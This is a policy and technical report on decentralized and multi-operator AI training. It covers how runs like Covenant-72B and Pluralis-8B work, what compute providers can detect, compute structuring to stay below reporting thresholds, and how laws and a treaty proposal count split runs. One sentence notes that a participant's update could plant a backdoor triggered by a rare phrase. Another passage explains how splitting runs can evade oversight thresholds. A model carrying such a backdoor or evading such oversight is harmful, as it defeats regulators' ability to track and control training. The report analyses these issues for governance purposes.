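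Two clusters are also much easier to coordinate than 20 participants, and training with only two copies of the model should cause almost no loss of quality.

### Machines that differ and disappear

A company that builds its own cluster buys identical accelerators and can replace one that breaks. Independent operators contribute whatever hardware they have, and some of their machines are too slow to keep up or lack the memory for their share of the model.

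Covenant AI handled differences in worker speed mostly by setting a minimum of eight B200s and giving everyone the same 20 minutes per round. Pluralis accepted a much wider range of hardware. Its trainers send more batches to faster workers, and in tests with 1-billion-parameter models, training tolerated speed differences of up to 10 to 1.

Machines that leave are a harder problem because standard training software fixes the list of machines at the start. When one disappears during an exchange, the others wait until a time limit expires, and then the whole job stops and must restart from its last saved state. During Pluralis-8B's 40-day run, nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, an average of one change every 45 minutes. A run that restarted after each departure would have made little progress.

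Agora, Pluralis's system, routes batches around a missing worker and lets the remaining workers on that stage average their parameters without it. In the 1-billion-parameter tests, though, quality fell when fewer than about 85 percent of the workers took part in the averaging, and recovered once the system removed the failing workers. New machines can also harm training because they start with outdated parameters, so Pluralis limits how quickly they join.

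Covenant AI kept spare participants, so another could immediately replace anyone who dropped out. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the software used 16.9 of those updates. There were still fewer participants than the organizers had planned for, and reaching the target amount of text would take longer, so they had to hold the learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters) constant for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run.

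### Checking strangers' work

Participants in an open run may submit useless updates by mistake, copy someone else's to collect a reward, or try to damage the model. Repeating all their work would reveal this but double the computation. Only approved participants could join the INTELLECT-1 and Consilience runs, which reduced the risk.

Covenant-72B scored participants' updates with a system called Gauntlet. A program called the validator measures the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's update. A useful update lowers the loss. To save time, the validator checks only some participants this way in each round and keeps a running ranking of all of them. It also runs quick tests on everyone, such as whether their copy of the model is up to date.

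Gauntlet uses a separate test to detect copying. It assigns each participant particular portions of the text, and the validator compares how much an update helps on those portions with how much it helps on others. An update should help most on the text used to train it. If it helps more on other text, the participant probably copied the update or trained on something else, and gets a negative score. Finally, the software scales down unusually large updates so that no participant can dominate the average.

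These checks are good at catching lazy participants but probably weaker against a careful saboteur. An update could lower the loss on ordinary text and still teach the model to behave badly in response to a rare phrase, and Gauntlet's score doesn't directly measure this. Before admitting a machine, Pluralis also verifies the software it runs, which makes cheating harder.

The checks also reintroduce some central control. Covenant-72B recorded its participants on a blockchain called Bittensor, but the validator chose whose updates counted, and participants exchanged updates through storage at one company, Cloudflare. Participants registered under blockchain identifiers rather than names. Lidin and colleagues regard their count of 70 as a minimum because an identifier can pass from one owner to another. But one owner could also hold several identifiers, so the number of independent operators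 could be higher or lower than 70.

### Copies of the weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone with a full copy can run the model. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require every participant to have a full copy. This was no problem for Covenant AI, which published the weights under an open license. For a developer that sells access to its model, each additional operator adds another place where the weights could leak. Developers that rent from cloud companies already accept this risk with one or two large partners under contract, but twenty small hosts, or strangers on the internet, would be much harder to supervise.

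Pipeline parallelism partly answers this, since each machine holds only one stage of the model. Avraham and colleagues write that in Agora "no single party ever possesses the full weights." This is plausible for contributors, although someone with machines in all seven stages might be able to assemble the model. The claim is doubtful for Pluralis itself, which hosts the service that saves the run's state and would presumably hold every stage. The company has also proposed "Unextractable Protocol Models", a technique meant to prevent anyone from extracting usable weights from a node.

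### Proposals to pool smaller facilities

Pluralis calls its overall plan Protocol Learning. It wants to use accelerators owned by universities, independent researchers and individuals, which are numerous but too scattered for conventional training. A shared set of rules would let any machine join a run, regardless of who owns it.

The plan addresses funding as much as engineering. Open models are hard to fund because once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without paying those who trained it. If no contributor can extract the weights, people can use the model only through the network, and the contributors can charge for access and share the income. Avraham and colleagues hope this would make frontier training affordable for groups that could never build a data center. However, the model wouldn't be open in the usual sense, since nobody could download it and run it alone.

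Covenant AI has a similar aim but pays people differently. Its Gauntlet system rewards participants during training according to how useful their updates are, and anyone can use the finished model for free. Lidin and colleagues argue that only organizations able to finance huge clusters can train large models today, and that pooling cheaper machines would lower this barrier.

Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, has a project to train across national computing clusters. There are far fewer of these clusters than gaming cards, but each has many matching accelerators and an accountable operator. A run across them would need only a handful of copies of the model and hardly any protection against fraud. The difficulties would be more administrative, such as getting several public institutions to reserve their machines for the same months.

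Large companies have less to gain from these methods. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind and Meta study them partly to use older hardware and cope with failures, but are unlikely to train over the public internet because they can afford more efficient data centers.

### Could pooled machines reach the frontier?

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training a frontier model over the internet was probably technically feasible but unlikely to happen this decade. It considered the training feasible because INTELLECT-1 left room to reduce network traffic. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers would halve the traffic, and sending only a quarter of the numbers would divide it by another four. The same connections could then carry the updates of a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase training text in proportion to model size, so the run would use 8 × 8 = 64 times as much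 computing.

Hiding the exchange behind computation, as in Streaming DiLoCo, allows a further increase. Epoch AI assumes that a model n times as large would also get a larger cluster. The time spent computing between exchanges then shrinks by a factor of n^0.7, while the exchange takes n times as long. Starting from 38 minutes of computing and 7 minutes of exchange, the two are equal when

38 ÷ n^0.7 = 7 × n

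which gives n ≈ 2.7. Epoch AI rounds this down to 2, for four times as much computing.

Together the two steps would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is close to GPT-4's scale but about a thirtieth of Grok 4's. The rest would have to come from methods that nobody has yet combined at scale. Epoch AI expects some of these methods to fail but thinks there are enough of them that bandwidth won't be the main obstacle. Covenant-72B supports this view, since it had 7.2 times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 and its training involved less waiting.

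Finding enough machines is more difficult. Epoch AI put the largest decentralized runs at about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models. It also found that decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and closing it would take

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5 years

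Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which corresponds to a starting gap of about 2,000-fold. With either figure, the two trends would cross around the end of 2030 or in 2031, so the trends alone only narrowly support Epoch AI's "not this decade".

Growth has probably slowed, however. Much of the increase since 2020 started from very small runs. Between the reports on INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, the size of the leading documented run grew eightfold in 15 months, or about fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but if that is the current rate, decentralized training is keeping pace with the frontier without catching up. Pluralis-8B, published in July 2026, was smaller than INTELLECT-1. If frontier runs have also continued to grow fivefold a year, the gap at the end of 2026 will be closer to 5,000-fold than 1,000-fold, unless somebody completes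 a much larger decentralized run.

The gap in computing speed may already have been wider than Epoch AI thought. It credits Covenant AI's network with 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site. The settings in the Covenant-72B paper point to a much lower speed. With all 20 places filled, a round covers 236 million tokens, which takes 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and lasts about 21 minutes. This comes to

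1.0 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

or roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI may have counted machines that weren't working on the model, or the figure may simply be a slip, because its later estimates of possible growth also make sense only from a starting point near 10¹⁷. At the lower speed, the network was nearly 4,000 times slower than Fairwater Atlanta, which could have done the whole Covenant-72B run in under half an hour.

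### Folding@home, Bitcoin and idle accelerators

Epoch AI judges how far such networks could grow by looking at two earlier projects that pooled computing power from many owners. The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Over 100 days, that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as training GPT-4 took.

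This estimate is generous, because a training run would get less out of the same machines. Folding@home could give each computer a separate piece of work, so its volunteers needed neither fast connections nor much memory. If a training run reached 30 percent of the machines' combined speed, the total would fall to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Bitcoin, the second comparison, is larger because its participants earn money. Epoch AI estimates that the network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, based on the network's speed and one mining company's costs. The same sum would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centers, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialized chips can't train a model, so the comparison shows only that a network without an owner can attract this much investment if it pays participants well.

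From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. With volunteers alone, they would reach about the lower end. To get near the upper end, a network would have to pay its contributors at least what they could earn by renting out their accelerators. Bitcoin pays miners with coins it creates, but a training network eventually needs customers for its models. No decentralized project has yet shown that it can earn money on that scale.

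Enough accelerators exist for a frontier-scale run. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with less than 2 percent of it in the largest data center. A run of Grok 4's size would need roughly 100,000 H100s for 100 days, under 1 percent of the stock. If each group of eight trained its own copy of the model, as in Covenant-72B, there would be over 12,000 copies. Rough extrapolations from DiLoCo experiments suggest that training with so many copies would take six to nine times as much computing, so the run would need 600,000 or more H100s.

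Epoch AI still expects decentralized projects to produce useful open models some way behind the frontier, because chips and training methods keep improving. It also points out that regulation enforced through large data centers wouldn't reach models small enough for decentralized training.

All of this concerns projects that must persuade many owners to contribute. A developer with money could instead rent 10,000 H100s from each of ten compute providers. Training would use only ten copies of the model, so the loss of quality would be small, and the providers would have reliable machines and contracts to honor. Epoch AI's doubts about amassing enough compute would hardly apply. No one has publicly tried multi-operator pretraining on this scale, but the obstacles that hold back volunteer networks wouldn't prevent it.

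## What can one compute provider see of a run it hosts only in part?

A compute provider that hosts part of a training run knows that it has a large customer. By studying how its machines behave, it can probably also tell that the customer is training a model. But it normally can't find out the run's total FLOP, which some rules are based on, because that total depends on what the customer is doing elsewhere.

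### What a provider records

Cloud companies charge for accelerators by the hour, so they have to record who rented which machines and for how long. They also collect data to keep the machines running. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used interviews and published privacy policies to work out what data providers have and how easily a customer could alter it.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer alter it? |
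|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Number and type of accelerators, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, at a likely cost in speed |
| How busy each accelerator and its memory are | At some providers | Partly, at a likely cost in speed |
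| Code, training data, settings of the run | No | Does not apply |

Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a data center, and sometimes charge for it. They can therefore record how much data a customer sends, when, and to which addresses.

Compute providers don't normally look at the contents of customers' data. Their contracts allow them to open customers' files only to keep the system working or when the law compels them. Some also offer "confidential computing", in which the chip shields a customer's code and data even from the company that owns the machine. Heim and colleagues hope customers will eventually use the same hardware to prove particular facts about a job, such as which data they trained on, without revealing anything else. Such a proof would cover only the work done on those machines.

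These records also leave out the customer's dealings with other companies. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates them as the most readily available monitoring method today, but identifies a main weakness: each provider's records don't cover machines that a developer owns or rents elsewhere.

Large customers are easy to notice. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that accelerators are scarce, so anyone who wants thousands of them has to ask in advance. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, which may already investigate whether the customer can pay. The provider can also ask what the machines are for, but Egan and Heim acknowledge that the answer may be hard to verify.

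### Recognizing training

A customer who orders tens of thousands of accelerators on one fast network is more likely than others to be planning a large training run. But running a popular model for users (inference) also takes many accelerators, so the provider needs more than the size of the order to tell the two apart.

Training has a different physical pattern from inference because only training includes a backward pass. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to keep its accelerators almost constantly busy, produce regular patterns of traffic between servers, and exchange little data with the outside world. Low external traffic is an unreliable sign of a split run, because its sites have to exchange data with one another.

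Researchers have trained classifiers to recognize such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite one that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy, based on records of over 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing system. They doubt that commercial providers would do as well, because researchers in this field mostly studied jobs they ran themselves, with standard software on a few kinds of machine. They also think a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

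A newer test by Rahman and Tajdari (2026), *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, covers more hardware, with nine types of NVIDIA accelerator from a laptop card to the B200. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work. Once a second, they sampled nine measurements that the accelerators already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, missing about 1 percent of training and wrongly flagging about 3 percent of other work. On a type of accelerator it had not learned from, it still classified over 99 percent of ordinary jobs correctly. It did much worse on the hardest jobs that the researchers had disguised, with 43 to 87 percent accuracy on kinds of disguise it hadn't seen before.

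Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200, so they didn't have to rely on the chip's own reports. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen. Parameter updates were especially recognizable, and every training recording contained at least one complete update. In a large run, a single batch can take five or ten seconds, so a monitor there would probably have to record for longer.

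Both results are encouraging, but the largest machine in either study had eight accelerators. A provider with thousands would have far more readings, which could make errors either harmless or worse. With a false alarm rate of 3 percent, a provider watching 1,000 accelerators that run only inference would see about 30 flagged in any half-minute. If different accelerators were flagged each time, averaging the readings over a few hours would remove nearly all the errors. But if one customer's software resembled training, the same false alarm would recur, and averaging wouldn't remove it. Small laboratory tests can't show which kind of error would be more common in a commercial data center.

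Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that classifying workloads from signals such as power use would probably be difficult if a state were trying to defeat it. The 2026 results make the method look more promising for ordinary cloud customers, because a customer who only rents a machine generally can't change the readings the provider takes from it. Ansari reports that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers. The drop may be small for large sites that use DiLoCo, because each site still runs ordinary training steps.

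Reinforcement learning is a more serious exception, because the machines that generate attempts at tasks only do inference. A provider that hosted only these machines, which did four-fifths of the computing in INTELLECT-2, could correctly classify their work as inference and still miss that it was part of a training run.

### Estimating how large the run is

A provider can estimate a customer's computing from its bills, a calculation that Heim and colleagues call compute accounting:

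FLOP = number of accelerators × peak speed × share of peak speed used × time

The provider knows the number of accelerators, their peak speed and how long they run. It can measure the share of peak speed they reach, or assume a typical figure. Ansari notes that the H100 already has built-in counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic between chips.

The provider can calculate an upper limit on the size of any run the customer carried out on its machines. The customer may instead have used them for several small runs, or for training at first and inference later. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model takes two to four times as much computing in total as the final run, because developers try out many versions. Workload classification can narrow down the possibilities by identifying which hours went into training.

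None of this helps with the part of the run that takes place elsewhere. For a split run, the ceiling applies only to the provider's own share, and the total could be two or twenty times as large. The provider could ask the customer whether the work is part of a larger run, but it couldn't check the answer against its own records.

Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track the rate of computing as well as the total. This would help if a developer trained a model for a few weeks with one provider and then moved it to the next. No provider would record a large total, but each would see an unusually large number of accelerators in use at once. The rate is less useful when several providers host the run at the same time, because each sees only a fraction of it.

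### From a single owner to many small hosts

If a developer runs all its own sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra and Meta did for Llama 4, no outside provider can observe the run. The developer has complete information about it, and outsiders mostly depend on what the developer chooses or is required to report. Heim and colleagues want in-house computing to come under the same oversight as rented computing. They warn that false reporting is especially tempting when the provider and the developer are the same firm or close financial partners, such as Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic.

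Classifiers alone don't solve this problem, because the owner controls the software that reports the measurements. Rahman and Tajdari's method would need tamper-resistant hardware to be trustworthy here. Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor avoids the owner's software, but an outsider would have to install and guard it at every site.

A cloud company has a much better view of a customer who trains in several of its regions. In NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn, Oracle could see the accelerators at each end and the traffic between them. Heim and colleagues consider it "relatively straightforward" for a provider to detect a run across its own data centers. The provider still has to add up the customer's use across regions, because checking each data center separately would miss the total.

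That sum is only right if the provider knows which accounts belong together. One developer could open several accounts, or rent through companies that hide their real owner. Egan and Heim believe cloud companies probably already look for customers with multiple accounts, because some people use them to get around terms of service. Hidden ownership is harder to uncover. Heim and colleagues suggest copying banks, which investigate who ultimately owns or controls a risky customer. This seems practical for the small number of customers who rent thousands of accelerators.

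When a customer splits a training run across several clouds, each provider has good records of its own share and almost none of the rest, even if the customer hides nothing. Google and Amazon each know that Anthropic also rents from the other, but neither could tell from its own billing records whether the other was hosting half of the same run, a different model, or inference for Anthropic's users. To add up the shares, the providers would have to exchange information, which raises problems of confidentiality and competition law.

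If a run were split among many small hosts, each would see even less of it. A host with one server of eight H100s could contribute about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed, less than half the compute used to train INTELLECT-1. Such a customer would not stand out. But supplying 100,000 accelerators would take 12,500 of these hosts, and someone would have to recruit and coordinate them. If the developer rented through a marketplace that lists many hosts' machines, the marketplace's operator would know more about the run than any host.

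In the open runs so far, such as Covenant-72B, the hosts' limited view of the run has mattered little in practice because the organizers published the plan and the participants knew what they were contributing to.

### Twenty sites with twenty operators

Scher and Thiergart warn that data centers with as few as about 5,000 accelerators could carry out a large run together, and that an international agreement might therefore have to cover quite small sites. Suppose a developer rents 5,000 H100s from each of 20 independent operators. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, the run comes to

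100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The rent in the table assumes an illustrative price of $2 per accelerator-hour.

| | One operator's share | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Accelerator-hours | 12 million | 240 million |
| Rent | $24 million | $480 million |
| Training compute | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Every operator would notice this customer. A $24 million contract is large enough for a sales team to negotiate, and 5,000 accelerators would run steadily for over three months. An operator with a good classifier would probably also recognize the work as training.

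The operator would then estimate the run at 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP or less, slightly below the usual estimate for GPT-4. The whole run is about two-thirds the size of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The operator's figure is accurate for its own site, but it is also a believable size for a complete training run, so the operator would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Splitting the work this way makes training considerably less efficient. If each site held one copy of the model and synchronized rarely, Epoch AI's rough extrapolation implies that 20 copies would need about 1.8 times as much computing as a single one. The result would be comparable to a run of about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at one site, which is still about ten times the scale of anything a single operator could see.

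### Traffic as a sign of a joint run

The sites in a joint run have to exchange updates, and each operator can measure the data that enters and leaves its own site. Kryś and colleagues think a provider might detect a split run from the volume of this data and the addresses it travels to and from. This seems likely to work for a run that synchronizes at every step. Every few seconds, each site would exchange data about as large as the model, always with the same partners, over links that the operator would probably have had to help set up.

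When sites synchronize less often, network traffic becomes a weaker sign that a provider is hosting part of a training run. In the earlier 100-billion-parameter example, average traffic fell from 160 gigabits per second to less than one. Large customers have other reasons to move data at the lower rate, such as copying training text between sites or making backups. Kryś and colleagues conclude that detection will be difficult unless cloud providers share information.

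Even clear evidence of a joint run wouldn't reveal its size. An operator can see where its customer sends data, but not how many accelerators are working at the other end. If the sites pass their updates around a ring, as in Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run, each operator sees traffic with only two neighbors, whether there are three sites or 23. If they use a central synchronizer, each operator may see only the synchronizer's address.

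An operator has stronger evidence when it can combine several signs. If a customer's accelerators are clearly training and the customer regularly exchanges data with another company's data center, the operator has good reason to ask questions. These signs don't prove that a single run spans both sites, because the developer might be training separate models at each and copying results between them.

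### Compute structuring

Some developers might split a run to stay below a reporting threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, after a practice in banking. American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Egan and Heim describe how people avoided these reports by breaking up large sums and depositing them on different days or in different accounts. Each deposit looked ordinary to the bank that received it. Structuring is now itself a crime in the United States.

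A developer can split a training run by using one provider after another, much like spreading deposits over several days, or by using several providers at once, like spreading deposits over several banks on the same day. Heim and colleagues discuss the sequential form. Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about the parallel form, because low-communication methods have made it much easier.

The analogy isn't perfect. Unlike deposits, the parts of a training run have to communicate, so a structured run leaves at least some traffic for a provider to find. But a provider has to estimate how much of a customer's computing was training, while a bank can count cash exactly. Splitting a run also counts as structuring only if the developer is trying to avoid a rule. A developer that splits a run because no single provider has enough free accelerators produces the same bills and traffic.

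In the 20-operator example, the whole run uses more than three times 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force, but each operator's share is only 17 percent of that threshold. Egan and Heim propose that providers set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of a threshold, which no operator's share would reach. Their proposal depends partly on most customers using either far less compute than the threshold or far more, which is a reasonable expectation for developers who aren't trying to avoid it.

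Heim and colleagues argue that structuring would be hard in practice. If the threshold is slightly above the size of current runs and the next generation of models needs ten times as much computing, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity, and avoiding detection would be harder still. This argument depends on the threshold keeping pace with the largest runs. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶, the run in the 20-operator example could be split equally among just four providers without any of them reaching it, although each share would be 85 percent of the threshold and trigger both of Egan and Heim's warnings.

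Seferis and Fist have argued that structuring is detectable. Rahman and Tajdari point out that detecting it requires every provider to be able to recognize training on its own machines, and their classifier is a step toward that. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was not keeping up with the risk.

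## Do laws and proposed treaties count a split run as one run?

Whether a split run counts as one run depends on what a rule measures. Laws in the European Union, California and New York count the total computing used to train a model, and dividing the work among sites or operators doesn't reduce that total. Rules about clusters of machines, or about a compute provider's customers, usually apply to one site or one provider at a time, so a developer can stay below their thresholds by splitting the same run among more sites or providers.

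### Rules about models

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the three laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. The model's provider must then assess and reduce those risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The provider is the organization that develops or commissions the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, not a company that only rents out the machines. A developer that trains with 20 operators must therefore protect infrastructure in 20 places that other companies control.

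The Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to generally count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. It suggests estimating the total from the hardware, using the same multiplication as in compute accounting. If the number of accelerators changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. The formula has no term for location, so 20 sites with 5,000 accelerators each give the same total as one site with 100,000.

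Under the guidelines, when a provider creates a model by averaging or merging separately trained weights, the computing used to produce all of them counts. A developer using DiLoCo therefore could not exclude any site's computing by arguing that each site trained its own model and that only the average of those models went on sale.

They also seem to cover reinforcement learning spread over several providers. If a model learns from synthetic data that isn't public, the compute used to generate that data counts, including the compute used for data the developer throws away. This appears to include the attempts that generators produce in a run like INTELLECT-2. The law would then count the generators' work as training compute, even though their host sees it only as inference.

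The compute that counts legally can still be less than the total on a developer's cloud bills, because the guidelines let providers leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning. Even a regulator with every invoice would have to work out which jobs counted.

Providers have to estimate the total before pretraining starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The estimate can be off by up to 30 percent, which matters only for runs near the threshold. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission's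 *General FAQ* states that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

One gap arises when two independent companies train a model in sequence. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another continues with 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. But under the Commission's rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if it adds more than a third of the original compute, and the second company adds 22 percent. It seems that neither company would have to notify the Commission. A developer couldn't use this gap by hiring the second company, because the guidelines treat work done on the developer's behalf as part of the same model. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, regardless of its training compute.

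The guidelines also cover models that many parties develop together. If a consortium puts such a model on the market, the provider is usually its coordinator but may be the consortium itself. No run of this kind has come near 10²⁵ FLOP, but Covenant-72B and Consilience 40B both exceed 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission normally regards a language model as general-purpose. That status carries lighter duties than apply above 10²⁵ FLOP, with some exemptions for open-source models.

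California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative. Because the threshold applies to the model, wherever the machines are, a developer can't restart the count by moving to another provider for the next phase. A developer would also have a weak case for treating each site's copy as a separate model, since the released model depends on all of them.

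New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate "in whole or in part in New York." Coverage therefore depends on location, but splitting a run can only bring more of it under the law. If one of 20 sites were in New York, the developer would arguably have developed the model there in part.

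Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies which only use, license or host other developers' models aren't frontier developers under the Act. "Host" probably refers to running finished models for users. An operator that rents out accelerators for training doesn't develop a model either, so the duties most likely stay with its customer. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a 2026 amendment that defines this group by revenue instead of compute, so a well-funded startup with little revenue would avoid them however large its training run.

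New York and the EU also differ in timing. New York requires a developer to publish its transparency report by the time it deploys a model, which can be months after training ends. The EU notification can arrive before training begins, while a regulator still has time to ask where the machines are. But the EU duties depend on putting the model on the European market, so a developer that trained a model in secret and kept it for its own research outside Europe would probably not have to notify anyone.

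### Rules about clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set separate thresholds for training runs and clusters. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order counted machines as one cluster only if they were in a single data center, were networked at over 100 Gbps, and could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

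In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed a rule to make this reporting regular. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) defines a cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking" of more than 300 Gbps. "Transitively" means that if one machine connects to a second and the second to a third, all three belong to the same cluster. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) points out that this threshold is higher than the order's 100 Gbps.

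The proposed definition also left out the condition that the machines be in a single data center. WhiteFiber has two sites 83 kilometers apart, connected by a link hundreds of times faster than 300 Gbps. They were two clusters under the order but could have been one under the proposed rule, if a link of that length counts as "data center networking", a term the proposal didn't define.

But neither definition works well for low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo. A developer using DiLoCo could connect its sites with links below both limits, even for a model like DeepSeek-V3, and each site would count as a separate cluster.

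The capacity threshold was also high. The 5,000 H100s at each site in the 20-operator example have a combined peak speed of

5,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 5 percent of the threshold. H100s are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would raise this to 10 percent. All 20 sites together would reach 9.9 × 10¹⁹ in 16-bit arithmetic, just under the threshold, or about 2 × 10²⁰ in 8-bit, well over it. The proposal referred to the "theoretical maximum" without specifying the number format. A large cloud company might have had to report its data center anyway because of the machines it rented to other customers, but that report would have described the building and not the developer's run.

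The other half of the proposed rule would have worked better against a split run. Anyone it covered who planned a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations in the next six months would have had to notify the Bureau, which would then have asked questions. The proposal defined a training run as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power" and set no condition on location. It covered American companies, their foreign branches and individuals in the United States, and its definition of a company included any organized group of people. A foreign company that rented machines from 20 American operators would not have been covered, even if every site was in the United States. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order behind it.

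### Rules about a provider's customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one of those customers trained a large AI model that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. Each company would be responsible only for its own customers. Any final or successor rule could set a different reporting trigger, which would largely determine whether a split run goes unreported.

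The proposal's trigger was the model's potential capabilities. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball asks how a cloud company could know its capabilities before the model was trained. A provider that hosted a twentieth of a run would find this even harder, since it would probably mistake the model for a much smaller one. Ball expected the department to settle on a compute threshold eventually.

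California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set such a threshold by requiring data centers to check any customer who used enough computing "to train a covered model." The original version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and later versions added a cost of over $100 million. In the 20-operator example, the whole run exceeds both thresholds, at 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $480 million, but each operator's share falls below both, at 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $24 million. A rule can therefore apply the same threshold to developers and providers and still cover the developer's whole run but none of the providers' shares.

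Checking a customer's identity is more robust than measuring how much computing it uses, provided the check applies to every customer. If all 20 operators had to record the true developer behind the contract, someone who later collected the records could add up the shares. The records may not exist if the check applies only above a high threshold, because each operator's share could fall below it.

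### A treaty that counts machines by joint use

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

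The treaty limits both runs and machines. Governments would have to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility under international monitoring. A cluster is covered if its total speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Its machines belong together if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are physically in the same place;
- the bandwidth between the separate machines adds up to more than 25 Gbps;
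- they are "networked to perform workloads together."

The limit of 16 follows from the limits on training. In 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore complete a run that needs approval, but would find a prohibited one impractical. People could get around the limit by combining many small clusters, so the treaty also forbids governments to break up clusters to avoid the definition. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to make covert distributed training harder.

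The condition on joint use would have made INTELLECT-1's 14 nodes count as one cluster of 112 accelerators. Each node had eight H100s, half the limit, so none would have had to be declared if clusters were defined by location alone. At 6 × 10²² FLOP, the run would also have needed approval. Pluralis-8B is a more extreme case, because hardly any contributor had a powerful machine, yet the pool of mostly gaming cards added up to roughly 41 H100s.

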